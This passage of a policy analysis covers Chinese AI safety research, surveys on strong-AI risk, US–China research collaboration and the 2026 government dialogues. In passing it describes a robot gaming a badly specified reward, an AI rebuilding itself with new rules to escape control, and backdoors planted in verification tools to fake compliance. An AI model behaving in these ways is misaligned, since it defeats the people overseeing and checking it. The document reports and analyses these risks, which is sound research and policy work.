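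Zhang also described loss of control as an immediate problem, before ChatGPT appeared. He told a conference in Wuzhen in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of robots only when machines approached human intelligence, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He distinguished deliberate misuse (滥用), which needs law and public supervision, from accidental misuse (误用), which needs thorough evaluation and supervision throughout research, development and use. The word *anquan* blurs a similar distinction between attacks and accidents.

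Zhang did not think perfect control was possible, or even desirable. He argued that if people want intelligent machines, they have to allow them some freedom and initiative. A robot that may act only on explicit instructions can't deal with a situation its instructions don't cover. Zhang has also warned of catastrophe if machines develop "subjective consciousness", so he shares some of the Peking University authors' fears. But unlike robustness and explainability, the main danger the paper describes can't be studied in present models.

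Researchers around Zhang were also already working on the problem he identified. For example, Tsinghua researchers built a robustness benchmark with a colleague from his company, RealAI. His concern led to experiments, or at least developed alongside them.

### A survey of 1,032 people

Essays by a few prominent scientists can't show what their colleagues thought. Zeng Yi, who led BAAI's research centre for AI ethics and safety, tried to find out with Sun in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*. Their online questionnaire had 13 questions and ran from 18 May to 14 July 2021. They discarded 17 invalid responses, which left 1,032.

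| Participants | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI scholars | 146 | 14.15% |
| AI research and development staff | 152 | 14.73% |
| People in other natural sciences | 282 | 27.33% |
| Scholars in the humanities and social sciences | 55 | 5.33% |
| People in other professions | 397 | 38.47% |

Of the participants, 77.13% said that strong AI should be developed, and 68.41% said that it poses an existential risk to humanity. If everyone answered both questions, at least 45.5% held both views, since the two shares add up to 145.5%. Support for development was lowest among scholars in the humanities and social sciences, at 63.64% (35 of 55). Participants outside AI were more likely than AI researchers to see an existential risk.

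In their written answers, participants worried most often that strong AI might be uncontrollable, and many also worried about unemployment and inequality. The benefit they mentioned most was higher productivity from machines that replace or enhance human work. About 73% named some benefit, 4% saw none or thought the harm would be greater, and the rest skipped the question.

The sample is not representative of Chinese AI researchers, or of Chinese people in general. Fewer than three in ten respondents worked in AI. Zeng and Sun posted the questionnaire publicly and shared it through WeChat and groups of friends, so people chose whether to take part. Those with firm opinions on strong AI or connections to AI ethics researchers were presumably more likely to respond.

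BAAI and three professional societies also invited 63 experts who held academic honours. Of these, 72.13% saw an existential risk and 79.03% favoured development. The first figure corresponds to 44 of 61 people, and it would have been about 42 if the experts had answered like participants overall. That difference is too small to show that eminent scientists were more worried than everyone else, but the answers suggest that the concern wasn't confined to people outside science.

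The wording matters even more, because participants had to say whether strong AI poses an existential risk, not how large the risk is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could honestly answer yes, as could someone who puts it at 90%. The questionnaire also used "strong AI" for both human-level AI and superintelligence, so a participant who thought human-level AI was safe but superintelligence was deadly had no way to say so.

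*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018), an international survey, asked researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences how likely an extremely bad long-run outcome was, such as human extinction. The median answer was 5%. A Chinese participant who agreed with that estimate could well have been among the 68%, so the two results don't conflict, but we can't tell from them which group was more worried.

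### Timelines in China and elsewhere

Zeng and Sun also asked when strong AI would arrive. The most common choice was 2050 and the next most common was after 2120. They concluded that Chinese participants expected strong AI somewhat later than researchers abroad.

This seems to contradict a 2016 survey of 352 researchers by Grace and colleagues. Respondents with first degrees from Asia gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task within 30 years (by about 2046). For those with first degrees from North America, the figure was 74 years (about 2090). The difference is large, although the Asian group included people who had since moved to America or Europe.

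Most of the contradiction comes from Zeng and Sun's misreading of a survey by the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh. They write that 90% of AI scholars in that survey believed the date would be around 2109. In fact, Walsh asked each expert for the year by which strong AI would be 90% likely, and 2109 was the median answer. To show that Chinese participants expected a delay, Zeng and Sun compare Walsh's 90% with the 89.08% of Chinese participants who chose "after 2120" or an earlier date.

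The Chinese figure of 89% is apparently just the share of participants who didn't answer "never", so it doesn't show whether they expected strong AI early or late. If nine of ten participants expected strong AI in 2040 and the tenth said never, the figure for "after 2120 or before" would be 90%. It would also be 90% if all nine had chosen 2200.

The most common choice, 2050, is a better basis for comparison, and it is close to the 2046 estimate from Asian respondents in the earlier survey. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because Grace and colleagues surveyed conference authors, while most participants in China didn't work in AI, and the most common answer may differ from the date with a 50% probability. Forecasts like these also depend heavily on wording. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the 50% date moved from 45 years away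 to 122, a larger difference than the one between Asia and North America.

The Chinese answers are not entirely consistent either. Only about 12% of those who worked in AI chose "never" when asked for a date, but about 24% did not say that strong AI could be achieved, so some of the doubters must have picked a date, perhaps a distant one. The honoured experts were cautious about the near future. Of the 62 who named the most advanced animal that autonomous AI could match by 2030, 13 chose the fruit fly, ten the rat and only three humans.

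### Why concern rarely became technical work

Chinese researchers knew about the dangers that people attributed to strong AI, and at least some took them seriously. Logogram considers it plausible that a few spoke about safety mainly to appear farsighted, but thinks it unlikely that the statements were meant to deceive foreigners, because most appeared in Chinese and many came from speeches to Chinese audiences. Insincerity is therefore a poor explanation for the lack of experiments before 2023.

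A better explanation is that strong AI seemed far off. A researcher who expected it around 2050 could believe it posed an existential risk and still think that current models were too primitive for studying that risk. Zhou also saw an alternative to safety research, which was to avoid building dangerous systems. Someone who accepts this advice has no reason to work out how to align strong AI, however worried they are.

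The emphasis on consciousness probably made the subject even harder. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang had treated superintelligence as an existential risk in an essay that ChinAI's *The Bostrom of China* introduced to English readers. In *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?* (2019), he argued that the danger lay in self-consciousness rather than capacity, and that an AI able to reflect on its own system would know how to rebuild itself with new rules. Zhou, Zhang and the Peking University authors also linked disobedience to consciousness. But He Sheng told the 2022 forum that science still had no good definition of consciousness, so a laboratory testing for this danger would not have known what to measure.

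Specification problems don't depend on consciousness. The cleaning robot can learn to tip out its bin with only a badly written reward and enough practice. A graduate student could have built that experiment in 2018. Writers who imagined the danger as a machine becoming conscious had less reason to look for it in simple programs, which may partly explain why reward hacking attracted so little Chinese research.

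None of this was unique to China. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 48% of respondents wanted society to give more priority to research on AI's risks. Yet few machine learning researchers in any country worked on those risks. In China, grants and publication rankings also favored work on Zhang's concerns over work on those in the Peking University paper.

Some of the same scientists spoke more forcefully after 2022. According to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), Zeng told the UN Security Council that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term, and signed two international statements on the dangers of AI. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he argued that safety should be the top priority. Huang called for investing as much in responding to risks as in development, but doubted that this would happen.

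Statements by a laboratory's leaders have been a poor guide to what it publishes. BAAI published little on safety despite Huang's early interest. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, joined the public debate much later. He proposed that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, like a 45-degree line on a graph, and his laboratory became one of China's most active in safety research. By then it could test language models that already gave dangerous answers.

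## Co-authorship, personal contacts and the case for joint research

Researchers in China and the United States write more papers together than those in any other two countries, and some of these papers are about AI safety. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest foreign partner of American safety researchers and has kept that position. Yet most American safety papers had no foreign co-author.

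### Who writes with whom

The same number of joint papers can make up a much larger share of one country's research than of the other's. ETO's figures for 2017–2022 imply about 12,000 safety articles with American authors and 3,600 with Chinese authors. If 900 articles had authors from both countries, for example, they would make up 7.5% of the American total but 25% of the Chinese total.

Chinese AI research as a whole depended little on foreign partners. Min, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?*, studied 712,878 AI papers from 2000 to 2019. Of the papers with at least one Chinese-affiliated author, more than 70% had no foreign co-author and fewer than 12% had an American one.

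More than half of the joint papers from 2000 onwards, and over 75% of those after 2018, had a first author in China. But only 40% to 45% had a last author, often the senior researcher, in China. Many of these papers may therefore have come from a student or young researcher in China working with an established professor abroad.

Joint papers were also more likely to be highly cited. Among AI articles from 2017 to 2021, 6.1% of those with both Chinese and American authors were in the most cited 1%, compared with 4.9% of American articles without Chinese authors and 3.3% of Chinese articles without American ones. This difference could exist even if collaboration did not improve the research, because authors in both countries mostly cite work from their own country, which gives a joint paper two large home audiences. Well-known researchers also probably find foreign partners more easily.

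### The slowdown after 2020

The number of joint US–China AI papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, but grew by only 2.1% from 2020 to 2021, the smallest annual increase of that period. These figures come from Stanford's AI Index, which Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) cite in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*. The pandemic kept many students and visiting researchers at home, which may explain part of the slowdown.

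Li and colleagues found a much sharper fall in machine learning. They studied 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences and calculated the share of co-author pairs working in different countries. In machine learning, the share was 4.952% in 2020–2024, far below the other fields in the study.

This measure depends on team size. A paper with five authors has ten pairs of authors. If one author works abroad, four of those pairs cross a border, so the score is 40%. With one foreign author among ten, the score is 20%. Teams have grown, so the average score can fall even if just as many papers have a foreign author. In computer vision, the share of papers with foreign partners rose to about 40% while the score for pairs declined from its peak.

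Team size can't explain the whole fall in international collaboration in machine learning, because the simple share of papers with foreign partners also dropped sharply. Gaps in the data might explain it. The study's list of highly cited papers gives no institution for several of them, including the paper on PyTorch, a popular software library. If many recent papers had the same gap and the calculation treated a missing country as domestic, collaboration would appear to fall sharply even if it hadn't.

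Li and colleagues suspect that worsening relations between China and the United States caused the decline. They cite the US–China share of international collaboration, which was about 8% in machine learning and 12.4% across all five fields. But in most fields the score for pairs peaked in 2010–2014, well before the worst of the political tension, so politics is at most part of the explanation.

### Laboratories, returnees and books

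Joint papers record only some of the contact between researchers. Microsoft Research Asia, for instance, influenced Chinese robustness research through its methods as well as its former staff. In 2015 a team there led by Kaiming He introduced residual networks, and the models that Tsinghua's momentum attack targeted two years later included one. The laboratory's main contribution was probably familiarity with international conferences and their standards, rather than an interest in safety.

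Returning researchers could bring a line of work with them. Song-Chun Zhu moved from California to Beijing in 2020, and the scout game paper on value alignment then had authors in both places. Min and colleagues cite a 2019 press report that recruitment programmes had attracted more than 1,600 AI researchers and experts back to China from the United States and elsewhere. That figure covers many kinds of expert, so it can't be compared directly with Sheehan and Zhuang's finding that only ten of 100 leading researchers in America, all of whom had published at NeurIPS, had gone to China by 2025.

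Books reached a wider audience. In *Human Compatible*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a machine should stay uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. Huang Tiejun and Zhang Hongjiang, then chairman of BAAI, endorsed the Chinese translation in 2021. Zhang also discussed the book with Russell at a leading Chinese AI conference.

A book like this can persuade a reader that alignment matters, but it doesn't supply the code, data and earlier results that a student needs to start an experiment.

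Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that later counted Chinese safety papers, tried to close this gap. It translated research on alignment into Chinese and, by its own account, organised the first lecture series on the subject in China. The speakers included Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, who had both co-written the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". One of its staff, Kwan Yee Ng, later helped write the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that the British government commissioned.

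BAAI's annual conference brought Chinese and foreign researchers together in person. At the June 2024 conference, according to Singer and colleagues, the American physicist Max Tegmark joined a discussion of AI safety, and several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically to the idea of a national safety institute.

### Two first-hand accounts

In a talk in February 2022, Ng said that Chinese researchers and policy advisers had shown more interest in AI safety over the past few years. She mentioned the 2021 paper on strong AI and the endorsements of Russell's book. But she said many Chinese safety researchers worked on robustness and interpretability rather than on problems closer to alignment, such as how to specify a goal.

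A year later, Lao Mein, a pseudonymous writer living in China, was much less hopeful in *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* (2023). Lao Mein reported that Chinese online forums on AI safety were used mostly by expatriates and people outside China, who wrote in English and repeated or translated Western ideas. The only significant organisation was Concordia AI, which Lao Mein calls by its Chinese name, Anyuan (安远). It was trying to build a field rather than doing research. Lao Mein knew of only one group doing technical alignment work, funded entirely by its founder.

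Lao Mein blamed this partly on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has supported much Western safety research. Lao Mein thought that many Chinese people found the movement's ideals naive but did not find AI safety itself strange. Colleagues found the subject interesting and said they would consider changing jobs if a company paid well for such work.

Readers objected that the post gave almost no evidence. One reader, who had last lived in China in 2015, replied that the country was too large and varied for such generalisations and that many young people there did care about helping others.

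Both accounts are most reliable on what the speaker saw directly. Ng knew what her organisation had translated and whom it had invited, and Lao Mein knew what colleagues said at work, but neither could observe the whole country. Ng also had a reason to stress signs of interest, because her employer wanted the field to grow. Lao Mein looked for researchers on forums that many of them may never have used.

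Later evidence suggests that Lao Mein's claim about a single group was too pessimistic or soon became outdated. Peking University published Safe RLHF about six months afterwards, and by May 2024 Concordia AI had identified 11 important groups working on the safety of frontier models.

The publication record supports Ng's account of robustness research, but less clearly the account of interpretability, where Chinese output lagged. Still, an advocate and a sceptic agreed that little technical work on alignment was being done. Their agreement makes the claim more believable than either account would alone, especially since Ng had no obvious interest in making it.

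### Barriers on both sides

American suppliers usually need a licence to export to organisations on the US government's Entity List. BAAI was on the list by June 2025, according to Singer and colleagues. 80,000 Hours says that Huawei, SenseTime and the language-model company Z.ai also face such restrictions, and warns that working for them could make it harder to join sensitive projects with American partners later.

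The list does not forbid writing papers with researchers at these organisations. *RobustART*, the 2021 robustness benchmark, had American and British co-authors even though SenseTime was already under restrictions. The list mainly affects equipment, software and unpublished technology, but a cautious university may avoid working with a listed organisation at all because it can't easily tell what is allowed.

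Military links raise a similar difficulty. Bucknall and colleagues explain that national guidelines often tell academics to consider whether a partner has such links and whether others could misuse the results. Beihang University, SenseTime's main partner on *RobustART*, specialises in aerospace and has long done defence research. *RobustART* is a public benchmark for image classifiers, but a foreign university would still have to decide whether Beihang's defence research matters more than the content of the project.

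Travel has also become harder. Since September 2020, Britain has required students from China and some other countries to pass security vetting before taking postgraduate courses in AI and other sensitive subjects. American authorities have looked more closely at Chinese researchers' backgrounds, and spending a long time in China can make it harder to get an American security clearance.

China also restricts research ties with other countries. More than six months of study abroad can disqualify people from some public-sector jobs, such as those in the police. In March 2021, the government responded to European sanctions by barring several European scholars and the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research centre, from travelling to China or doing business there. The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, restricts the export of "important data", which could complicate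 a joint project that used records from Chinese cars or hospitals. Most robustness research avoided this problem because it used public image collections.

Restrictions on AI models came later. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes private talks that Chinese officials began in June 2026 about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including those whose weights anyone could download. By late October, China had introduced new export controls on AI, but Concordia AI wrote in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that they would not mean the end of open-weight models. Foreign safety researchers have a strong interest in keeping access to open weights, which let them test a Chinese model without a visa, a partner or permission.

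### Arguments for and against joint research

Supporters of joint research point out that the harm from dangerous AI would cross borders. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that people could misuse a model to cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whether a company built it in San Francisco or Shenzhen. The United States and China therefore each have reason to want the other's systems to be safe.

The United States helped a rival in this way in the early 1960s, when it shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. An accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too, and the locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. The comparison is less helpful for AI, because a method that makes a language model safer may be part of the same training that makes it useful.

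Collaboration can also combine skills that no single group has. For example, translated English data worked poorly for training a detector of offensive Chinese comments, so testing a model in both languages requires people who know both well.

Bucknall and colleagues set out four risks against these benefits. Joint safety research might

- make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways;
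- help a rival more than it helps one's own side;
- reveal secrets about other sensitive technology, such as weaknesses in a power grid; or
- give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software.

How much these risks matter depends on what would happen without the collaboration. Chinese and American researchers already publish most robustness results openly, so a rival can read them either way. A joint project adds only what papers would leave out, such as practical know-how, unpublished results and access to computers. The benefits have to be judged the same way, because groups that publish separately can also learn from each other.

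### Robustness, safe reinforcement learning and verification

By this standard, joint work on robustness adds little risk but only a moderate benefit. Adversarial training generally makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary images, so it is not an obvious way to build more capable AI. The usual datasets are public, and partners do not need to exchange commercial or military models.

The research has military uses. An army could use the same defences to stop an enemy from disguising vehicles, and criminals as well as engineers can learn from a published attack how to fool a system. But the momentum attack was public from 2017, and keeping foreign co-authors off later papers would not have made it secret. The best reason to collaborate on this research is to have outsiders test a defence before anyone relies on it. Two American researchers did this without a joint project when they broke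 Tsinghua's winning entry.

Safe reinforcement learning carries greater risks. Better safety can directly increase what people can do with a robot, because one that keeps within its limits is easier to use outside a laboratory. MACPO, by researchers working in China, Germany and Britain, trains several agents to cooperate without breaking their limits, an ability that both warehouse robots and groups of military drones need.

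Safety methods for language models can also improve performance. Bucknall and colleagues give reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example, and Safe RLHF had this effect too. Such methods can also enforce almost any limit. A developer could use Safe RLHF to make a model less likely to give instructions for making weapons, or could label criticism of a government as harmful and make the model less likely to produce that. A joint project could keep to simulated robots and public models, but its members could not control what others later used its methods to restrict.

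Collaboration adds most in verification. Bucknall and colleagues use the word for any technical way to check a claim about an AI system. Suppose two governments agree that no company may train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power. Each needs evidence that the other is keeping the agreement, and neither will trust a measuring device that the other built alone. Separate publication can't solve this, because the device is only useful if both sides accept it.

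Such research need not make AI more capable, since it can confirm a claim without revealing anything else. Similarly, the Open Skies Treaty let countries photograph one another's territory from the air, but only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution.

Cooperation on verification still carries risks. An inspector who visits a data centre to count chips might also learn how its owners protect it. A partner could hide a backdoor in the verification tool and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. Researchers who have studied backdoors, including many Chinese groups, would be well suited to finding those flaws.

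Formal verification, the kind of mathematical proof that China's science ministry sought in 2020, is less ready for use. Bucknall and colleagues judge current methods inadequate for language models and for complex agents that interact with people. Verification might also uncover properties the developers did not know about, which could help a rival.

Bucknall and colleagues also consider shared safety standards relatively low in risk, because these mostly consist of what both sides already know. They are more cautious about shared computers, which people could use for other purposes, and about tests of dangerous abilities. To measure how much a model could help with a cyberattack, testers have to get the best possible performance out of it, and the techniques for doing that could improve the model.

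### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In February 2025, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Its supporters presented it as China's equivalent of the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries had set up. Singer and colleagues interviewed dozens of people about its origins.

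The association is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, BAAI, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the think tank CAICT. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who chaired the committee behind the 2021 ethical norms. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, introduced it to foreign audiences. In a document for the launch, the organisers called for early warnings about AI systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans".

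Britain gave its institute about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff, but in June 2025 Singer and colleagues could identify no dedicated staff, budget or research teams at the Chinese association. The association does not test models itself, though some of its members do. Its main job was to represent China in international discussions.

### Whether ideas spread without institutions

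Singer and colleagues see the association as evidence that ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems without a treaty or a formal international body. Chinese scientists took part in foreign discussions, adapted what they learned to conditions at home and then persuaded officials to support it. A second example is the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in a domestic scheme, after companies elsewhere made similar promises at a summit in Seoul.

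These examples from after 2022 are less informal than the claim suggests. Governments organised the summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024, and the British and American AI safety institutes gave Chinese scientists a model to copy. Without the summits and institutes, the same ideas might have stayed in universities.

Technical research before 2023 is better evidence for the claim. Chinese groups took up adversarial examples and constrained reinforcement learning without any agreement between governments, by reading papers, downloading code and competing for the same conferences. Min and colleagues found a similar pattern across AI. They compared the keywords of Chinese and American papers and calculated the delay at which the two matched best. The average delay was 5.6 years in 2000–2009, one year in 2015 and zero in 2018.

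The last figure is less reliable because the data end in 2019. For American papers from 2018, the method could not detect a delay longer than one year, however far behind Chinese research was. But for papers from 2015, it could have detected a delay of up to four years, and the delay it found was only one year, so most of the decline is probably real.

Singer and colleagues object to an optimistic reading of this evidence. They think the government supports the association mainly because it wants to take part in global discussions, and that economic growth remains the government's more immediate priority. The association's name fits this view, since "safety" comes before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. Its website also appeared to exist only in English.

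An account from the American side supports the same conclusion. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a participant in the Biden administration's efforts recalls that Beijing at first gave talks on AI risk "a cold shoulder". It became interested after realising that other countries expected the two leading powers to show leadership and that it would give up little by talking. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, the organization aims to help developing countries catch up in AI, which is easier to explain as diplomacy than as concern about accidents.

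But diplomatic motives don't make the scientists insincere. Yao, Zeng and others had warned about AI before there was an association to lead, and they may have used the government's wish for influence to win support for their concerns. Domestic measures are a better test of official interest, since they bring less prestige abroad and can cost Chinese companies money. China has made some progress on these. AI Safety in China reported in September 2026 that the national AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and to biological risks, and that China had a third version of its AI safety framework. If officials begin to require companies to test for such risks, diplomacy alone will no longer explain their interest.

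### The US–China dialogue in 2026

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and they went badly. The Carnegie Endowment explains that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. That November, the two presidents did agree that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

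Direct contact on AI safety then stopped for about two years. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to set up a new dialogue between the governments, as AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reported. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, however, counted AI among the critical issues that had received only "a light touch".

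Americans disagreed about how to use the opportunity. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommended a modest exchange of technical practice on shared problems such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems. It proposed that both sides send technical experts and senior officials, and leave export controls out of the discussion. McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argued that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on safety, and that Washington should combine a narrow dialogue with the strongest possible pressure through export controls.

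Both proposals favor talks with a narrow agenda. They differ more on what should accompany the talks, and mainly on whether pressure makes cooperation more likely. Pressure could make cooperation less likely if Chinese officials see safety as another excuse for restrictions. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, notes that Chinese state media have already accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

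Former American officials also told Chow (2026) that talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese officials could reasonably regard this insight as a leak, so the argument may win support for the dialogue in Washington but make the Chinese side less willing to speak openly.

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States, China's commerce ministry said on 24 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Within days, the two governments had agreed to discuss the technology's risks and benefits again in November and to open a channel for communicating about it, according to Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026), which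 cited Reuters. American officials called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and China described dialogue with the US as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said the new dialogue had started. A treasury secretary and a commerce ministry are unusual hosts for a discussion of AI accidents. Their involvement gives the talks a regular schedule, but it also places them alongside disputes over tariffs and export controls, the kind that had derailed the Geneva meeting.
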